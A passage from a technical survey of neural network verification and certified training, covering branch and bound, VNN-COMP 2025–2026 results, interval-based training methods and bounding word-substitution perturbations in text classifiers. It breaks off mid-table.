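Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier keeps a list of undecided cases, takes one, splits it and bounds both halves. A half with a positive bound is verified. If the verifier finds a counterexample in either half, the whole search ends. Any half that remains undecided goes back on the list. With k unstable ReLUs there could be 2ᵏ final cases, which is why exact verification is hard. In practice, a good bound settles many cases after a few splits, so they don't need to be split further. That is why verifiers devote so much computation to the bound, even though splitting alone would eventually settle every case.

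Splitting the interval of a sigmoid or another curved function leaves each piece curved, but lines fit the shorter pieces more closely. Ladner and colleagues list GenBaB, an extension for such functions, as a component of α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026.

#### Splitting inputs instead of ReLUs

A verifier can also cut the input box, which can make even interval bounds tight enough to verify it. If we cut the example's box into vertical strips along x₁, each with half-width r, IBP with elision gives a lower limit of 0.2 − 2r in every strip. Halving three times produces eight strips with r = 0.05, and all of them pass. Cutting along x₂ instead doesn't work, because the interval rule loses its precision on x₁ and the bound for the lowest strip stays at −0.6 however thin the strips become. Tools therefore need a heuristic for choosing where to cut, because a poor choice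 can waste most of the search.

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. For an MNIST image, halving every pixel's range once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks, according to its developers' description in the 2026 competition report.

#### Carrying the split into the bound

The bound of 0.7 in the first case above is valid but loose, since the true minimum under the condition x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 is 1.2. The 0.7 comes from the corner (0.6, 0.1), which belongs to the other case because x₁ is larger than x₂ there. Ordinary bound propagation can't use such a condition, because its last step minimises over a box and the condition cuts the box diagonally.

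β-CROWN brings the condition back with a multiplier β, which can be any number from zero upwards. In the first case x₁ − x₂ is never positive, so adding β times that quantity can only lower the margin:

margin ≥ x₁ + x₂ + β(x₁ − x₂)

The right-hand side is still linear, so the verifier can minimise it over the whole box as before. For β between 0 and 1, the minimum is 0.7 + 0.5β. At β = 1 the expression becomes 2x₁ and the bound is 1.2, which is exact. Each split ReLU has its own multiplier, which the verifier tunes with the same gradient search it uses for the slopes. The single split here hardly needs a multiplier, since the bound of 0.7 was already positive. But deep in a search, when dozens of split conditions apply, a bound that ignores them can leave many failure-free branches unresolved.

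The calculation consists of matrix operations, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle many subdomains at once, tens of thousands according to Li and colleagues. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team added a step that discards parts of a subdomain that the bounds have already ruled out and tightens the limits on the rest. The team reports in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), that this can cut the problem size and running time by more than half on one type of control problem.

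#### Cutting planes and mixed-integer solvers

A cutting plane is an extra inequality, such as the two-ReLU constraint above, that every real input satisfies but some points in the relaxation do not. GCP-CROWN, another component of α,β-CROWN, includes cutting planes in bound propagation the way β-CROWN includes splits, by giving each one a multiplier and optimising that multiplier along with the rest. A later method, BICCOS, derives new cutting planes from branches that the search has already explored. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, uses a related technique from logic solvers called clause learning, which records combinations of ReLU states that have proved impossible so that the search does not try them again.

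Cutting planes come from mixed-integer programming, which offers a more direct route to an exact answer. A mixed-integer solver minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU with input z and output h gets a variable a that must be 0 (inactive) or 1 (active), together with four constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

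If a is 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z. So the program describes the network exactly, and its minimum is the true worst margin. If we let a take fractional values, the constraints describe the triangle from before. A mixed-integer solver first solves this relaxation as a linear program, then branches on the variables that came out fractional and adds cutting planes.

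For a given case, the linear program is at least as precise as linear propagation with the same limits, but it takes much longer to solve. Li and colleagues argue that general-purpose solvers scale poorly because they make little use of GPUs and parallel computation. They may be biased because they develop a competing tool, but the competition results are consistent with their claim. Their tool still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, with limits from α-CROWN. Good limits reduce the number of ReLUs that need a whole-number variable and tighten the triangles of those that still need one.

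### What verifiers can handle now

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Kaulen and colleagues report that eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew during the evaluation. The organisers scored 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The networks ranged in size from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, in the image classifier VGG-16.

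Thirteen tools took part in July 2026, and the regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 cases. Ladner and colleagues give α,β-CROWN a score of 2,344 out of 2,400, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279 and PyRAT with 1,814. Vibecheck was a new tool that its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. It combines slope optimisation, mixed-integer programming and a GPU-based branch-and-bound search.

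α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 cases, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This share depends heavily on the choice of cases. Almost a third of them come from one benchmark with very small sentence classifiers, which the two leading tools solved completely, and without it the figure drops to 91%. The winning team also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, although participants voted on which ones to include. On the other side, the proposers of several image benchmarks had removed every case that plain CROWN could prove, so the remaining cases were harder than average.

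Verifying neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance has become much faster. When Katz and colleagues analysed these networks with 300 ReLUs in 2017, some properties took days and others did not finish. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case.

The 209 cases that α,β-CROWN left open are concentrated in a few places:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Cases | Undecided |
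|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 77 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 40 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 28 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 23 |
| Networks trained for certification | not listed | 60 | 22 |
| All other regular benchmarks | about 100 to 138 million | 2,533 | 19 |

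The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The two vision transformers are among the smaller image networks in the competition, with two or three layers, and are tested with an epsilon of only 1/255, yet they account for more than a third of the undecided cases. The same tool proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, which is roughly two thousand times larger, although some of these properties allow changes to only one pixel. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. But the benchmark's proposers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so it would probably not expose a wrong proof. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights and activations are restricted to two values. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of those 45 cases and left nine undecided.

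Longer time limits help, but they still leave some cases undecided. For the benchmark of networks trained for certification, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases. On CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 2/255, 14.33% of the images were undecided for a wide network and 6.58% for a narrower one. The certified accuracies were 60.28% for the wide network and 66.04% for the narrower one, but if all the undecided images were robust, they would be 74.61% and 72.62%, reversing the ranking. Verification was therefore too slow to establish which of the two networks is more robust.

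### Choosing a method

Two simple entries in the 2026 competition help to separate the value of tighter bounds from the value of splitting. Agate used interval bounds and split the input box. SuperSimple used CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting. The table gives the number of properties that each of them proved, with α,β-CROWN for comparison:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Intervals, split inputs (Agate) | Linear bounds, no splits (SuperSimple) | Linear bounds with splits (α,β-CROWN) |
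|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 85 | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 162 | 161 | 418 |
| Sheared MNIST digits | 792 | 0 | 53 | 64 |
| Malware classification | about 4,000 | 0 | 120 | 121 |

Crude bounds on many small boxes worked better than good bounds on one large box when the network had five inputs. With thousands of inputs, interval bounds proved nothing, and linear bounds without splitting produced nearly all the proofs. The comparison is rough because Agate was an early version and SuperSimple ran without a GPU, but the pattern fits the theory of input splitting.

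Running an attack before any of these methods makes sense because a refuted case needs no bound. SuperSimple's basic PGD search found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for the winner.

Interval bounds are the right choice when the verifier must run millions of times, as in a training loop, or when training has already made the network's intervals tight. They take so little compute that they are worth trying first. On a deep network with ordinary training they will almost certainly fail, and switching to a tighter method is then better than reducing epsilon until they succeed.

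Linear bounds are a sensible default for a single image and a convolutional network with up to a few million parameters. If memory or time runs short, CROWN-IBP avoids the intermediate passes. If the bound is slightly negative, optimising the slopes is the next thing to try, because it uses the same bounding method and can stop as soon as the bound turns positive.

Splitting is worthwhile when the verifier has minutes rather than seconds for each case and the optimised bound is close to zero. If the network has at most a few dozen inputs, the verifier can split the input box. With more inputs, it should split ReLUs, preferably including the split conditions in the bound computation. A mixed-integer solver is a reasonable alternative for small networks with few unstable ReLUs. The number of unstable ReLUs at the chosen epsilon, which one quick bounding pass can count, predicts running time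 better than the number of parameters does. If thousands remain unstable and the bound is far below zero, extra hours of splitting will probably not settle the case, and it is better to retrain the network to have tighter bounds.

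## Training image classifiers that intervals can certify

Certified training computes bounds inside the training loop, so that gradient descent adjusts the weights until the network's worst-case performance is both good and easy to bound. The resulting classifier usually misclassifies more unperturbed images than one trained in the ordinary way.

### A loss computed from worst-case logits

Classifiers normally learn by minimising cross-entropy. For an image with true class y and logits s, this loss is

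ℓ(s, y) = log(1 + Σ exp(sⱼ − s_y)), summed over every rival class j.

The loss depends only on each wrong class's score minus the true class's score, and it rises whenever one of these differences rises. If a verifier supplies an upper bound on every difference over the perturbation set, putting those bounds into the loss formula gives an upper bound on the loss of any perturbed image.

Gowal and colleagues use IBP for the limits. They form a set of worst-case logits, in which the true class has its lower limit and every rival its upper limit, and minimise

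L = κ · ℓ(ordinary logits) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst-case logits).

The weight κ, between 0 and 1, balances the first term, which measures fit to the data, against the second, which measures how far the network is from being certifiable. When epsilon is zero, the two terms are equal and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Gowal and colleagues also tried penalising each rival class's lead separately, but cross-entropy gave better verified accuracy on every dataset and network size they tested.

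The two-input network from the earlier sections shows what the second term does. Its margin is 1 on the original input (a loss of 0.31). At an epsilon of 0.4, the true worst margin is 0.2 (a loss of 0.60), but IBP with elision can only guarantee −0.6 (a loss of 1.04). Gradient descent can reduce this last loss by raising the margin or by narrowing the intervals. For example, giving the second hidden unit a bias of −1.3 narrows the intervals by keeping that unit at zero over the whole box. The margin is then x₁ + x₂, IBP returns its exact minimum of 0.7, and the loss falls to 0.40. The prediction is now certified, but the network can no longer use one of its two hidden units on this input.

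### Raising epsilon from zero

Training on this loss at the full epsilon from the start tends to fail. In an untrained network the intervals can widen more than a thousandfold within a few layers, so the worst-case logits depend mostly on the overall size of the weights and hardly at all on the image. The quickest way to reduce the loss is then to shrink all the weights. With ten classes, a network whose weights are all zero has a loss of log 10, about 2.3, at any epsilon, which is far better than a loss in the hundreds even though the network is useless. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, report that training on IBP alone frequently diverges.

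Gowal and colleagues address this by changing epsilon and κ gradually. They start with epsilon at 0 and κ at 1, which is ordinary training, then slowly raise epsilon to its target and lower κ to ½. While epsilon is tiny, even a loose network has narrow intervals, so the loss still carries information about the classes. Each small increase widens the intervals a little, and training has time to tighten them again. In their ablation study, the epsilon schedule proved necessary. They say the κ schedule helps produce more balanced networks with higher clean accuracy.

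The target can exceed the epsilon used in testing. Their best MNIST network at an epsilon of 0.3 came from training at 0.4.

Kaulen and colleagues note that the original schedule took hundreds of epochs. Shi and colleagues shortened it by using the smaller initial weights described earlier, a regularisation term in the first phase of training, and batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using statistics from the current batch of images. Later IBP-based methods adopted these changes.

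### The results of 2018

The table gives error rates for the networks that Gowal and colleagues trained with IBP. The last column gives the earlier verified error that they compare theirs with.

| Dataset | Epsilon | Clean error | Error under PGD | Verified error | Earlier verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% | 3.67% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% | 19.32% |
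| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% | 78.22% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% | none |

These results were striking for such a crude bound. On MNIST at 0.3, the verified error fell by more than half, and the clean error of 1.66% was only a percentage point above that of ordinary training. IBP did worse than Wong and colleagues' tighter bound only on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. IBP also benefited from its speed. Wong and colleagues' method took more than thirty times as long per epoch on the small MNIST network, and Gowal and colleagues could not scale it to their largest network.

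Clean accuracy fell sharply on harder datasets. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean error was 50.51%, about three times the 16.66% from ordinary training. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, clean error was 84.04%, compared with 48.84% from ordinary training. The ImageNet network's verified error was 93.87%, so 613 of the 10,000 validation images were certified. A classifier that always gave the same answer would get about 10 of them, so the certificates were not trivial, but the network was too inaccurate to be useful. An exact solver was too slow for its 1.8 million hidden units, so the verified error comes from interval bounds alone and may overstate the true figure.

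### How the network adapts to the bound

After IBP training, intervals are often nearly as good as an exact solver. Gowal and colleagues checked their networks with both:

| Dataset | Epsilon | Verified error, IBP alone | Verified error, exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% |
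| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP proved 3,156 images robust and the solver proved 3,204, or 48 more. At 2/255, the solver proved 590 more than IBP. The gap is most likely smaller at 8/255 because training with a larger epsilon penalises loose intervals more heavily. This fits the earlier tightness measurements, in which the network trained at 8/255 had tighter intervals. The gap on MNIST is also widest at the smallest epsilon, the only one of the four rows where the network was trained at 0.2 rather than 0.4.

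IBP training adapts a network specifically to interval bounds. Zhang and colleagues verified IBP-trained networks with linear bounds, which are normally tighter. For an MNIST network at 0.3, the verified error was 10.68% with IBP, 65.26% with CROWN and 97.77% with Wong and colleagues' bound. Linear bounds get their precision from cancellation, and IBP training leaves little of it. Their lower lines can also still fall below zero, which interval limits cannot do. For a network trained this way, the interval check, which takes little compute, should therefore come first, and CROWN without optimisation or splitting is a poor substitute.

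Certified training also makes exact verification easier, because it leaves fewer unstable ReLUs (those that change state within the box) and so fewer cases for branch and bound. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained networks with the main certified training methods under common conditions and estimated how many ReLUs were unstable. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many as a network trained with a leading adversarial method.

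### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

IBP computes one of the loosest bounds in use, yet it has trained better networks than most methods with tighter bounds. This is known as the paradox of certified training, because every sound method minimises an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, and one would expect a tighter bound to work better.

Jovanović and colleagues, whose work Mao and colleagues cite in *CTBENCH*, attribute the problem to two other properties of the bound, its continuity and sensitivity. Gradient descent takes small steps in the weights and relies on the loss changing predictably from one step to the next.

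Standard CROWN's bounds can jump because its rule of thumb for the lower line switches the slope from 1 to 0 when u falls to −l or below. For a ReLU whose input runs from −0.8 to just over 0.8, the slope is 1 and the lower bound on the output is −0.8. If a tiny change in the weights takes the upper limit just below 0.8, the slope switches to 0 and the lower bound jumps to 0. The gradient doesn't account for these jumps, so a step that should reduce the loss can increase it. The interval rule's lower bound, ReLU(l), is 0 on both sides of the switch and changes continuously everywhere.

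Sensitivity is how sharply the bound changes when the weights change. In IBP, each layer's limits are piecewise linear functions of that layer's own weights. In linear bound propagation, the slope of the upper line is u/(u − l), which depends on all the earlier weights, and the backward pass multiplies it by those weights again. With several layers, the bound becomes a ratio of products, and its gradient may reliably predict how the bound changes only for very small changes in the weights.

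Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, that linear bounds restrict the weights too much. They trained a small MNIST network with Wong and colleagues' method while raising epsilon from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs. The size of the second layer's weights never grew, and it began to shrink at an epsilon of about 0.2 while the verified error climbed. When they repeated the experiment with their own method, the weights kept growing and the error did not climb much. They present their explanation as a conjecture, and an experiment on one small network can't settle it. The results also fit the first explanation, because an optimiser that cannot minimise a jagged loss may shrink the weights instead.

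Balauca and colleagues have tried smoothing the loss, which should make tighter bounds work better than the interval bound if jaggedness is the only problem. But according to Mao and colleagues, the interval bound is still the most effective one for training.

#### CROWN-IBP

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, CROWN-IBP, uses a tight bound when it matters most. Early in training, when intervals are at their loosest, it relies on the single backward pass described earlier. As epsilon rises, it shifts to pure intervals. The lower limit on each margin is

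(1 − β) · (IBP limit) + β · (CROWN-IBP limit),

with β falling from 1 to 0. A weighted average of two valid lower limits is itself valid, so the loss remains a true upper bound throughout.

CROWN-IBP trains a network using interval bounds from a forward pass and tighter linear bounds from a backward pass. Zhang and colleagues report that it lowered the verified error on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255 to 46.03%, from 55.88% with interval training alone, when both networks were checked with interval bounds. The backward pass has to bound the margin between the true class and every other class, so the computation grows with the number of classes. Xu and colleagues later removed this dependence by bounding the loss directly, which made the method practical on datasets with hundreds of classes.

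In the *CTBENCH* comparison, CROWN-IBP certified 1.1 points more than IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but 2.7 points fewer at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it certified 2.3 points more. The paradox is therefore a tendency that strengthens as epsilon grows, and tighter bounds help in some settings.

### Mixing attacks with intervals

The leading methods since 2023 minimise a loss between the loss on an attacked image, which underestimates the worst case, and the IBP loss, which overestimates it. This means they no longer minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The certificate is no weaker, because the training loss only affects the weights, and a sound verifier still has to cover the whole perturbation set after training.

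SABR, by Müller and colleagues, computes the IBP loss over only a small part of the original box. It runs a PGD attack to find a point with high loss, then places a much smaller box around that point, shifting it if necessary to keep it inside the original. Since intervals widen with the size of the box, this removes most of the excess width. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also multiplies the interval after each ReLU by a constant below 1.

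MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues, leaves the box alone and averages the two losses:

L = (1 − α) · (loss on the attacked image) + α · (IBP loss).

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its attack searches a larger box than the one the certificate will cover.

For the two-input network at an epsilon of 0.4, an attack lowers x₂ to 0.1 and finds the true worst margin, 0.2. A SABR box with a quarter of the original width is then centred at (1, 0.2), and the interval rules give a margin of 0 over it.

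| Loss computed from | Margin used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1 | 0.31 |
| Attack | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| SABR, quarter-width box | 0 | 0.69 |
| MTL-IBP, α = ¼ | 0.2 and −0.6 | 0.71 |
| IBP with elision | −0.6 | 1.04 |

SABR and MTL-IBP each have a parameter that moves the training loss between the attack loss and the IBP loss. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, calls such losses expressive if they increase continuously and monotonically as the parameter moves towards IBP. TAPS, another method of this kind, uses IBP for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, so that IBP's overestimate of the loss and the attack's underestimate partly cancel.

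The best weight for the IBP term can be surprisingly small, close to training on attacks alone. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports a test of eight weights between 0.05 and 0.0005 on TinyImageNet. As the weight fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped steeply.

As a side effect, intervals can no longer certify many of these networks. Mao and colleagues measured tightness across methods and found that, at small epsilons, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest intervals, with a tightness close to zero. At large epsilons they found no clear relationship. Such networks need branch and bound to be certified, and De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image. For ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, training took about four days and verification about twelve.

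#### Learning from a network that cannot be certified

Two methods from 2026 use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. Such a network usually has good clean accuracy and resists attacks well, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about it. De Palma's CC-Dist trains a student with the same architecture and a mixed loss, both to be certifiable and to reproduce the teacher's last hidden layer. AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compares output probabilities instead. It uses the MTL-IBP loss but replaces the correct label for the attacked image with the probabilities that the teacher gives the original image.

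On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the AD-CERT teacher had a clean accuracy of 88.67%, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. The student had a clean accuracy of 79.21% and a certified accuracy of 65.08%.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Published figures for these methods are hard to compare, because researchers tend to tune their own method carefully and quote older results for the rest. Mao and colleagues retrained the established methods with one seven-layer convolutional architecture, one verifier and a systematic search over settings. They also corrected errors in how published code handled batch normalisation. Almost every method improved, and the older ones often improved most.

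The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. The first four rows come from *CTBENCH*. The rest are figures that *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports alongside them. Of these, only AD-CERT ran in the same library as the first four, and it used a different verifier.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
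| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

Ordinary training of the same architecture gives a clean accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet.

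Certified training has made real progress at small epsilons. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, mixing attacks into training raised certified accuracy by about eight points over well-tuned IBP, and clean accuracy by more than ten. On TinyImageNet, CC-Dist's clean accuracy is within about four points of ordinary training's.

Certified accuracy at 8/255 has hardly improved. Well-tuned IBP reaches 35.28% and the best of its successors 35.84%, although clean accuracy has risen by a few points. Gowal and colleagues' 2018 network already reached 32.04%. Progress on MNIST at 0.3 has also been small. In the published figures, the best newer method cut IBP's certified error by about 8%, but Mao and colleagues found a cut of about 2.5% under equal conditions.

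Kaulen and colleagues also found that earlier advances looked smaller than claimed, especially at large epsilons. They argue that a single pair of clean and certified accuracies cannot rank methods that trade one for the other. So they ran an automated search for each method's whole frontier, the settings at which neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. Neither SABR nor MTL-IBP was best everywhere. SABR was generally stronger where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

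Half-point differences at the top of the table are too small to rely on. When AD-CERT's developers retrained CC-Dist in their own library with their own teacher, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, nearly five points below the published figure. They acknowledge that more tuning might close the gap. One of the competition networks in the previous section had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, higher than AD-CERT's 65.08%.

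SortNet, in the last row, has an architecture without ReLUs which guarantees that no logit can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. A margin above 2ε therefore certifies a prediction without intervals. SortNet leads by 4.5 points at 8/255 but is far behind in the other two columns.

*CTBENCH* does not cover ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. On this dataset, De Palma reports that CC-Dist, averaged over six runs, reaches a certified accuracy of 14.12% and a clean accuracy of 28.62% at 1/255, compared with 6.13% and 15.96% in 2018. The adversarially trained teacher has a clean accuracy of 40.30%. Certificates for full-size ImageNet photographs come from randomized smoothing, which gives a different kind of guarantee.

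Mao and colleagues tried to certify networks from six training methods on the 10,000 MNIST test images at a perturbation radius of 0.3. They found 452 images that had no certificate from any network and 9,180 that had one from all six. If the failures were independent, almost every image would have had a certificate from at least one network, so the difficulty evidently lies partly in the images themselves. They suggest that training could present easier images first.

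### What interval-certifiable networks can compute

Intervals themselves may be the cause of the stagnation at 8/255. Two theorems address this possibility, and they seem at first to conflict.

Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that ReLU networks with tight intervals can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. For any tolerance, there is a network whose interval limits on every box in the region lie within that tolerance of the function's true minimum and maximum on that box. The proof builds the function out of thin slices, each a sum of small local bumps capped at a fixed height to stop the errors from adding up.

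Mirman and colleagues then proved that for any network that classifies as few as three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis cannot verify. They also showed that no ReLU network can represent certain simple functions of one variable with exact intervals.

A network with one hidden layer that computes |x| illustrates the problem. As x increases, each hidden unit's contribution to the output either never falls or never rises. If P is the sum of the first group and N the sum of the second, then |x| = P + N, leaving aside a constant. As x goes from 0 to r, the output rises by r. N never rises, so P must rise by at least r. By the same argument, N must fall by at least r as x goes from −r to 0. Interval arithmetic bounds P and N separately, so its output interval over the box from −r to r is at least 2r wide, although the true range, from 0 to r, is only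 r wide. No choice of weights or number of hidden units avoids this, but extra layers can.

The theorems are compatible because Baader and colleagues construct a network for a given function and tolerance, whereas Mirman and colleagues take a given network and find a specification on which it fails. That specification may demand more precision than the network's tolerance allows.

De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at large epsilons because SortNet is so far ahead there. But SortNet computes a continuous function, and its margins stay above zero throughout the box for every image it certifies. By the first theorem, a ReLU network could therefore approximate SortNet closely enough to have positive interval bounds on all the same images, and IBP alone could certify at least 40.39% of the CIFAR-10 test set. Any limitation must then lie in the size of network required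 or in what gradient descent can find. Size alone could be prohibitive, because a construction from local bumps needs a grid over the input space, and even two grid positions for each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 inputs would make 2³⁰⁷² cells.

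## Describing word and character changes as an input region

Bound propagation starts from a continuous region of input values. For images, this region is the box formed by the permitted changes. The permitted changes to a sentence are a finite list of other sentences, which a verifier has to enclose in a continuous region before it can compute any bounds.

A text classifier first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each symbol in the text, which may be a word, a character or a fragment of a word. The network receives these vectors as a single list, so a 200-word review with 300 numbers per word becomes 60,000 numbers. The layers that follow can be the same kinds that image networks use.

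Replacing "good" with "nice" changes one word's embedding in a single jump, and there is usually no word between the two. Pixel values are also discrete, but with 256 grey levels, valid images are closely spaced throughout the box of allowed changes around an image. Almost no vector in a region of embedding space corresponds to a word.

### Substitution sets and how fast they multiply

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) gave each position in a text a substitution set, made up of the original word and its allowed replacements. The perturbation set contains every text that can be formed by choosing one word from each substitution set. To build the substitution sets, they took up to eight near neighbours of each word in a space of word vectors that keeps antonyms apart. They then used a language model to drop substitutes that made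 the surrounding text much less probable, but the remaining substitutes may still change the meaning.

They computed all the sets from the original text. In the earlier attack they built on, each replacement affected which replacements were allowed next, and the same word could change repeatedly and drift from its first meaning. That makes it hard to say which texts an attacker can reach, and a certificate needs a definite set of those texts.

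The number of variants is the product of the set sizes. If 103 words have one alternative each, there are 2¹⁰³ variants, or about 10³¹. This is also the median number of variants per review for the IMDB film reviews that Jia and colleagues used, and the maximum is 10²⁷¹.

A budget, written δ, limits how many symbols may change in one text. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, tested typos in which each letter can change to one neighbouring letter on the keyboard. A text with n letters has 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 versions with at most two typos, counting the original. One of their examples, "you've seen them a million times", has 26 letters and 2,951 misspelt versions with up to three typos. The table gives the largest number of versions for any test text in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection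 of sentences from film reviews, and in AG News, a collection of news items.

| Allowed changes | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, synonyms | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| SST, typos | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| AG News, typos | 722 | 260,282 | not computed |

Exhaustive checking is still possible at these counts. Huang and colleagues could do it for up to three typos per input in SST and up to two in AG News, but checking robustness to more typos requires bounds.

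Giving all words that can replace one another the same embedding would make verification unnecessary, because a substitution would not change the network's input, but it would also merge words that a sentiment classifier has to tell apart. A word's neighbours, the words that can replace it, have neighbours of their own, so whole chains of words would have to share an embedding. In the 50,000-word vocabulary used by Jia and colleagues, this puts 19,122 words into a single class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Of the remaining words, 79% have no neighbours, so merging would not affect them.

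### A box around the substitutes

The simplest region lets each embedding coordinate range from its smallest to its largest value over the substitution set. This is the smallest axis-aligned box that contains all the word vectors, so the method remains sound.

Suppose a word has the vector (1.0, 0.2), its two substitutes have the vectors (0.6, 0.6) and (1.4, 0.5), and the network's score is x + y. The three words score 1.2, 1.2 and 1.9. The box around them runs from 0.6 to 1.4 in x and from 0.2 to 0.6 in y, so its lowest score is 0.8, at the corner (0.6, 0.2), which combines the x of one word with the y of another. This is the dependency problem again, now arising before the first layer. If the prediction stays the same for all scores above 1, it is robust to both substitutions, but this can't be proved from the box because the box includes scores below 1.

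The verifier can avoid the loss in this example by computing x + y for each word and then taking the smallest and largest results, which gives the exact range of 1.2 to 1.9. Jia and colleagues point out that a verifier can delay forming the box for as long as the network processes each word separately.

The network then begins to combine words. Exact bounds are still easy to compute for a single unit that adds contributions from several words, because when every word can change independently, the lowest total is the sum of the lowest contributions. But the dependency problem returns when two units reach their lowest values with different substitutes for the same word.

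### A budget and the simplex

The box lets every word change at once. That suits an attacker who may replace all of them, but not one who may replace only two or three. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed a different region, which they call a simplex.

With a budget of one substitution, the input region can be defined as the convex hull, in embedding space, of the original text and every text that differs from it by one permitted substitution. If there are M possible single substitutions, the hull is the set of all weighted averages of these M + 1 points.

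For a larger budget, the number of texts grows too quickly to list the points. Instead, the method keeps the M single-change points and moves each one δ times as far from the original. If x₀ is the embedded original and p is the text after one substitution, the new vertex is

x₀ + δ(p − x₀).

This stretched region contains every text within the budget. Changes at different positions affect different blocks of the input, so their differences from x₀ add up. When δ = 2, a text with two substitutions is x₀ + (p₁ − x₀) + (p₂ − x₀), the midpoint between the two corresponding vertices. For a text with fewer than δ substitutions, the remaining weight goes to x₀.

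The stretched vertices generally do not represent any text. With a budget of two, replacing (1.0, 0.2) with (0.6, 0.6) produces a vertex at (0.2, 1.0), which is twice as far from the original point as the substitute is.

To see how much the region loses, consider a linear score and a text with five changeable words. Changing them one at a time lowers the score by 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With a budget of two, the worst real text lowers it by 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The worst vertex of the simplex lowers it by 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, and a box that ignores the budget allows all five changes, for a total of 1.2. The same calculation for other budgets gives:

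| Budget | Exact worst drop | Simplex | Box |
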